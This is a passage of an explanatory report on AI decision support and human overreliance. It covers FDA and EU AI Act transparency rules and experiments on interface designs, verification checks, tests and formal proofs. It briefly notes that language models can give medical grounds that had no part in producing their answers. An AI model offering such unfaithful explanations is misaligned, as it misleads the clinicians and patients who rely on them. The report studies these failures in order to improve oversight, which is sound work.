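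GPT-4 in the radiology experiment would fail the first criterion because it analysed scans, however clear its steps were. The image models in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues would fail for the same reason. A product similar to CORA, which worked from text and showed its sources, might qualify for the exemption. So might the kidney-dose tool from the opening example, which shows the patient's data and the formula. The CORA study is therefore a better guide to the exempt tools than the radiology experiment, although CORA's result is less encouraging.

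Under the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers explain their software in plain language. CITI Program, which provides research ethics training, lists what this includes: the intended users and patients, the data the software needs, a summary of how the developer built and tested it, and its known limitations. The output should also point out missing or unusual inputs. In the kidney case, a warning about an adult weight of 176 kg could have prompted the reader to check the chart.

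The FDA treats time pressure as a reason to doubt that a professional can review the software's advice. Its 2022 guidance dealt with urgent decisions under the third criterion, and the 2026 revision moved most of that discussion to the fourth. National Law Review reports that the agency will consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026* links this approach to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, which the FDA considers more likely when professionals lack time to weigh other information.

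In one example from its current guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against one type of tool that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. If the same tool predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, the FDA will regulate it as a device. But Covington points out that the agency has not said in general when a decision is "time-critical".

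The trials support part of this approach. A hurried doctor would plausibly check less, though none of these trials compared hurried doctors with unhurried ones. They do show that having time is not enough. The AI-trained doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case and the radiologists had no time limit, but wrong advice still misled some of them.

The fourth criterion also depends on what a professional does with the displayed basis. The physicians who used CORA had to rate every passage before giving a final answer. When they thought a passage supported a wrong answer, they abandoned their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. As worded, the criterion concerns what the developer intends the software to enable, so a developer could meet it without measuring how often doctors accept wrong recommendations.

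What counts as the "basis" is also less clear when a language model writes the explanation. The kidney tool calculates the dose from the formula and the patient's data, which are also the medical grounds for that dose. A language model can give medical grounds that had no part in producing its answer. Those grounds may still be enough to check a dose, but not a prediction such as whether a patient will return to hospital.

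Under the third criterion, the FDA generally does not regard a specific diagnosis or instruction as a mere recommendation, though it now intends to tolerate a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. In the radiology experiment, doctors who saw five options accepted far more of the model's wrong first choices than doctors who saw one diagnosis, even though offering several options sounds safer because it leaves the choice to the doctor.

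### The European duties

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI in many products that already need outside safety assessment, such as medical devices, and AI for sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as emergency triage and decisions about public benefits. The Act does not exempt software just because a professional can review it.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, describe any features that help to explain its output. These rules do not require providers to display a reasoning trace. A hospital might benefit more from knowing how often the system is wrong, and for which patients, than from seeing its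 reasoning steps.

Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Where appropriate, overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on automated output. The doctors in the Pakistan trial had studied how to evaluate a model's output critically, but planted errors still lowered their scores by 14 points. Awareness may have prevented worse results, but a hospital could not treat it as sufficient oversight. The ability to override the AI is not sufficient either, since every doctor in these trials was free to reject its advice.

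These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Articles 13 and 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation of some decisions that affect them. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must clearly explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. There are exceptions, including for critical infrastructure. The article was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. But it depends on which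 systems count as high-risk, and the rules on those systems have been delayed, so it is uncertain whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

Patients may get less from Article 86 than they expect. It covers a triage system on the high-risk list, but not software that is high-risk only because it is part of a medical device, which would include many diagnostic tools. Where it does apply, its value depends on whether the explanation is faithful. In the earlier housing example, an office that copied its explanation from an unfaithful display would give the applicant a clear answer that was no use in an appeal. None of the medical trials tested explanations on the people affected by a decision, so they offer no evidence on how well those people would notice an unfaithful one.

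## Designs meant to help readers reject wrong answers

Some designs not only let people reject the AI's advice but also change when it appears, what appears next to it, or whether it appears at all. A useful design lowers the share of wrong answers that readers accept (F) without greatly lowering the share of right answers they accept (H). This is hard because anything that makes readers warier in general will lower both.

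The AI's accuracy determines how much of H a designer can afford to lose. In a two-option task, a design that lowers both rates improves decisions only if

(1 − p) × fall in F > p × fall in H

When the AI is right half the time, a one-point fall in F makes up for a one-point fall in H, but when the AI is right 90% of the time, F has to fall nine points to make up for it. Several of the experiments below used AIs that were wrong on a quarter to a half of the questions, so a design that did well in them could still make decisions worse with a more accurate AI.

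### Asking for an answer first, or delaying the advice

*Cognitive forcing functions* interrupt a quick judgment before someone acts on it. Doctors sometimes use checklists or a "diagnostic time-out" for this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such functions with 199 American crowd workers in *To Trust or to Think*. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a substitute with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested both. On a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the right ingredient and suggested replacing another one.

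Some people saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately. With the forcing designs, people had to answer alone before they saw the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it. The table shows how well they picked the ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
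| Followed the AI when it was wrong (F) | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs cut F by 16 points but raised overall accuracy by only 1 point. People did 19 points better on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, which alone would have raised overall accuracy by almost 5 points. They must therefore have done about 5 points worse when the AI was right (roughly 67% compared with 72%), because they rejected some good advice. By these rough figures, d′ still rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, so people may have become somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong. But if the AI had been right 90% of the time, the same changes would have lowered their overall accuracy by 2 or 3 points.

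People using the forcing designs still did much worse than people without AI on the cases the AI got wrong. The designs also had a weaker effect on the whole decision, which included the substitute. There, F fell only from 30% to 26%, and the difference was not significant.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. On average the dislike was milder: people rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but their lower trust and lower willingness to use the system could have been due to chance. The dislike was clearer among people who say they enjoy thinking hard. The researchers also conclude that these people benefited most, which could widen the gap between them and everyone else. They did benefit more on the whole decision, but when the AI was wrong, the two groups improved by similar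 amounts at choosing the ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%.

Later experiments suggest that answering before seeing the AI's answer gives readers limited protection. The hiring managers described earlier made their own decisions before they saw the AI's recommendation, but its reasoning still made them agree with it more. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 students worked on visual puzzles, choosing the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They answered first, then could change their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation of it. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the AI's answer but rose after the explanation, even though their accuracy did not.

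A person's own first answer may help mainly when they have some reason to believe it. When the students disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 82% of the time if they were least confident in their own and 36% of the time if they were most confident. Paying people for accuracy is another way to make them think harder, but in the film experiment it only slightly improved the accuracy of people using AI.

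### Sources beside the answer

A link to a source lets readers check an answer against text the model did not write. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effect of sources with 308 American adults. Participants answered eight two-option factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, each after seeing a reply from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Replies included an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

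The last two columns apply the earlier accuracy formula to an AI that is right half the time and to one that is right 90% of the time.

| Reply | H | F | d′ | Accuracy at p = 0.5 | Accuracy at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 45% | 63% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 48% | 72% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | 53% | 69% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | 52% | 74% |

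The negative d′ values mean that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what readers already believed.

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. But the best design depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right half the time, sources alone give the highest accuracy. If it is right 90% of the time, adding an explanation does better, because it persuades people to accept more answers and most of them are right. Kim and colleagues also warn that sources alone could lower overall accuracy when the AI knows much more than its users.

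People took longer when answers came with sources. They spent an average of 1.39 minutes on a wrong answer with sources and 0.89 minutes on a wrong answer alone. For right answers, the difference was only about 11 seconds. Some people who saw wrong answers probably noticed a conflict between the answer and the source and tried to resolve it.

However, most people (189 of the 308) never opened a source, and when links were available, people clicked on at least one in only 26% of cases. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer more often than those who didn't (37.0% vs. 24.2% of the time), but they were still wrong in most cases. Some of the difference between the two groups may come from more careful people clicking more, since people chose whether to click.

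The sources in the experiment were also real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, so a reader who opened one beside a wrong answer would often find that it contradicted the answer. Sources may help less when a model searches for support for its own answer, because it may find passages that only seem to agree, as CORA sometimes did in the dermatology study.

### Contradictions that readers can see

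Three of the twelve explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its own figures, 213 million people in Brazil and 430 million on the continent, put the share at about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

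Without any explanation, readers accepted about 73% of wrong answers. A contradiction in the explanation therefore seems to have done little more than cancel the explanation's persuasive effect, and about seven in ten readers still accepted an answer that its own explanation undermined. The result is tentative because the contradictions arose by accident in three questions. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment cannot show how often one would lead readers to reject a right answer.

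The researchers suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions. This would help with some errors, but not with the kidney dose, because no line of that display contradicts another.

Readers could also look for contradictions by questioning the model. In a smaller study by the same team, 16 people used ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions, then tried the same questions again with follow-up prompts, such as asking why its answer might be wrong. In 44 of 47 attempts, they ended with the same answer. Their confidence rose in 19 attempts and fell in 8. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but readers who feel surer of an answer after questioning a chatbot have not necessarily checked it.

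### Linking each claim to its evidence

A citation usually points to a whole document, so the reader has to find the relevant part. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to reduce that work for scientists who ask a language model about research papers. The system splits the papers and the model's answer into separate claims and matches them, so the reader can see which claims in the answer have support in the papers, which have none, and which claims from the papers the answer leaves out. Showing what was left out could help because readers of the moral explanations often missed omissions.

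Twenty-six researchers each edited model-written text in two tasks, one with PaperTrail and one with ordinary citations. They trusted the model significantly less after using PaperTrail, but they did not change its text significantly more. Participants liked the idea of a detailed breakdown but found that it cluttered the screen. The research team thinks that time pressure and mental effort kept participants from acting on their doubts.

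This illustrates why trust is a poor measure of reliance, but it doesn't show that PaperTrail failed to help people reject errors. The researchers measured reliance by how many characters participants changed. A participant could delete a false sentence while changing very little text, or rewrite every sentence in their own style and leave all the false claims in place. Estimating H and F would require counting how many supported and unsupported claims survived the editing.

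PaperTrail uses language models for part of the matching, so it can also make mistakes. If it marks a false claim as supported, a reader may check that claim less carefully. If it misses the evidence for a true claim, the reader may delete the claim. Even a perfect match shows only that a claim agrees with the papers in the collection, which may be wrong.

### Arguments on both sides

An interface can also show a case against the answer next to the case for it. This should lower F by giving readers objections they might not have thought of. But it may also lower H, since the model has to object to right answers too.

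In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2024), Chenglei Si and colleagues had 80 crowd workers judge factual claims. The workers relied too much on a model's explanation when it was wrong. Showing them explanations of both why a claim might be true and why it might be false reduced this overreliance, but they did not do significantly better than with search results. In the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, arguments for and against also seemed to lower F without lowering H, but that could be due to chance.

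This works only if the two arguments differ in quality. A reader who can't judge them may choose the better-written one after reading twice as much text. The design seems most promising when one side can point to something easy to check, such as a weight in the wrong unit.

### Confidence figures

A confidence figure takes only a moment to read. If the AI gives higher figures to its right answers than to its wrong ones, readers can accept the answers with high figures and spend their time checking those with low ones. This would lower F with little loss of H. If the AI is just as confident when it is wrong, the figure can't help.

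Cohen and colleagues compared confidence figures with explanations in two further experiments, one with 100 students solving visual puzzles and one with 80 students answering LSAT questions. Each group had 20 students, who answered ten questions with an AI that got six right and four wrong. The confidence display gave a probability for every possible answer. In the table, "corrected" means that the student rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the right one. It excludes students who rejected the AI's answer but chose another wrong one, so F could be lower than a calculation from these figures would give.

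| Task and display | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: AI explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT: answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT: AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT: expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT: probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

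On the puzzles, students shown probabilities corrected more than twice as many wrong answers as students shown explanations. But across all the displays that included the AI's answer, the differences in correction fell just short of significance (p = .055), and accuracy did not differ significantly either. The two groups also saw answers from different systems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the explanations and a network trained on this type of puzzle for the probabilities, so some of the difference may reflect which mistakes were easier to correct.

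On the LSAT questions, the explanations did best. Students who saw them corrected 38 of 80 wrong answers, compared with 22 of 80 for those who saw only the answer. A rough 95% interval for the difference is 5 to 35 percentage points, and accounting for each student having judged four of these answers would widen it. This is some of the strongest evidence that written explanations can help people reject wrong answers as well as accept right ones. It conflicts with the larger law school experiment, in which summaries of GPT-5's reasoning did not improve scores, and with Bansal and colleagues' finding that explanations hurt people's performance when the AI was wrong.

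One possible reason is that the text beside wrong answers differed between the studies. Bansal's team wrote its arguments for wrong answers in the same convincing tone as the rest. In the newer study, ChatGPT-5 wrote the explanations, and its arguments for the four wrong answers may have had visible gaps. With only four such answers, those gaps could have greatly affected the result. The paper also reports the same test statistic for correction and for accuracy on the LSAT, so one may be a copying error.

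The probabilities may have failed on the LSAT because the model often assigned very high probabilities to its wrong answers. On the puzzles, it more often spread the probability over several options, which gave students a reason to look again. A developer can check for this overconfidence before showing the probabilities to anyone by comparing the model's confidence on right and wrong answers.

Explaining why the AI is uncertain does not seem to add much. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports a fact-checking experiment in which people were more confident in their decisions when the AI was more certain (an average of about 5.9 out of 7) than when it was less certain (about 5.6). Explaining the uncertainty did not change their confidence. People who saw that explanation were almost equally confident whether the AI's advice was right (5.80) or wrong (5.76).

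### Withholding doubtful advice

If an AI can tell when it is likely to be wrong, it could withhold its answer in those cases, an approach called *selective prediction*. Readers cannot accept a wrong answer they never see, but they also lose any right answers the system withholds. In the beer and book reviews that Bansal and colleagues used, withholding the less confident half of the AI's answers would have hidden 7 of the 8 wrong answers and 18 right ones in each set.

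Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias*, tested whether clinicians decide as well as they would without AI when the system withholds a doubtful estimate. Several of the researchers had also run the earlier trial of heat maps. The team asked 259 American clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. Each clinician treated three patients alone and then six with an AI that estimated the likelihood of each condition. For about half of the clinicians, the system withheld its doubtful estimates and displayed a message that it "defers to you".

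The researchers already knew the right diagnoses, so they could withhold nearly all the harmful predictions and few of the good ones. An AI in a real hospital would have to guess which of its predictions were wrong. The table covers only the predictions that the researchers had marked for withholding, about nine in ten of which were wrong:

| | Clinician alone | AI's predictions shown | AI's predictions withheld |
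|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Gave a treatment that the patient didn't need | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed a treatment that the patient needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions recovered some of the lost accuracy, and the remaining 7-point gap could be due to chance. Clinicians stopped giving the extra unneeded treatments, but they still missed needed ones as often as when they saw the wrong predictions. Jabbour and colleagues point out that in this illness, missing a needed treatment may do more harm than giving an unneeded one.

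Clinicians seem to have taken the lack of an AI estimate for a condition as a sign that the patient didn't have it. They had to confirm beforehand that the message did not mean this, but they may not have kept it in mind. The system also still showed its estimates for the other conditions, which may have drawn attention away from the missing one. Clinicians who had used decision software before returned to their unaided accuracy of 61%, while the others reached only 55%, compared with 64% unaided. This comparison is exploratory, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

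Cohen and colleagues calculated what would happen under a rule that automatically accepted the AI's top answer when it was far more probable than its second choice, and otherwise kept the student's answer. On the visual puzzles, this would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. The share of right AI answers accepted would have risen from 75.8% to 95.0%, but the share of wrong ones corrected would have fallen from 37.5% to 31.2%. The rule improves accuracy by stopping people from rejecting good advice, but nobody would check the AI's confident mistakes. The researchers applied it to answers students had already given, so they did not test how people would behave under it.

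### Checks that do not depend on the text

All these designs leave the reader to judge an argument or decide when to be suspicious. For some answers, a separate program can do the check instead. A good check should lower F with little effect on H, because its result depends on the answer and not on how convincing the display is. According to the verification-cost account, this could work better than more text because the reader only has to look at the result.

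The kidney example shows what the check must start from. Repeating the displayed calculation only reproduces the error, so the check has to go back to the patient's chart. Suppose that the interface copies the weight and its unit directly from the chart, links the number to that entry, and does the conversion itself:

> Weight: 176 lb (from chart) = 80 kg
> Recalculated from chart: (140 − 70) × 80 / (72 × 2.0) = 38.9 mL/min
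> Tool's result: 85.6 mL/min. **The results do not match.**

The pharmacist can now catch the error without noticing that 176 kg is suspicious. She sees that the two results differ, and one click takes her to the entry that explains why. When the tool has the right weight, the results agree, so the check gives her no reason to reject a good dose. The check can't detect an error in the chart itself, such as a weight taken from the wrong patient, because both calculations would use the same wrong number. It also can't show whether the formula suits this patient, and it could raise a false alarm if the chart's weight is outdated and the tool has used a newer one.

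Software tests work in a similar way. A coding assistant may say that it has written a function to find the median, the middle value of a list, and give the plausible explanation that the function sorts the numbers and picks the one in the middle. A test runs the function on a list whose median is known and checks the result. For 3, 1 and 2, the function correctly returns 2. For 1, 2, 3 and 4, it returns 3, but the median is 2.5, because a list with an even number of values has two in the middle and the median is their average. The second test finds the mistake without anyone reading the explanation.

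Passing a test shows only that a program works for the inputs in the test. If the assistant wrote both the program and the tests, it may have made the same mistake in both, such as considering only lists with an odd number of values. A developer gets better evidence from tests that someone else wrote, or from examples whose answers she already knows. Correct code can also fail a test if the expected answer is wrong.

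A *formal proof* can cover every possible input. To produce one, a person or a model writes a statement in a precise formal language, then a proof in which each step follows from definitions, axioms or earlier results by fixed rules. A proof checker, such as the core of the program Lean, checks every step. If the checker works correctly and accepts the proof, the statement follows from those axioms and definitions, even if the model that wrote the proof is unreliable and its explanation is nonsense. A rejected proof doesn't show that the statement is false, since another proof might succeed.

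A proof checker's guarantee applies only to the formal statement, which may not mean what the reader thinks it means. For example, a checker could accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square. The statement is true only because no such numbers exist, so the reader learns nothing about primes from it. In a longer statement, a condition that nothing can satisfy could be harder to spot.

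The kidney tool could have this problem too. Its developer might prove that, for every age, weight and creatinine level, the program advises the full dose only if the formula gives at least 60. Even with a flawless proof, the program would still advise the full dose for this patient, because the proven statement treats weight as a plain number, and the formula gives 85.6 when the weight is entered as 176. A better statement would require every weight to have a unit and the program to convert pounds to kilograms. No valid proof could then exist for a program that ignores the unit, because this patient would be a counterexample.

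Someone therefore still has to compare the formal statement with the claim that matters. This is often much easier than checking the whole proof, because a statement of a few lines may need a proof of thousands. But that person must be able to read the formal language and know the subject well enough to notice a missing condition. A model can translate the statement into ordinary English, but if the translation leaves out a condition, the reader is again relying on a plausible explanation.
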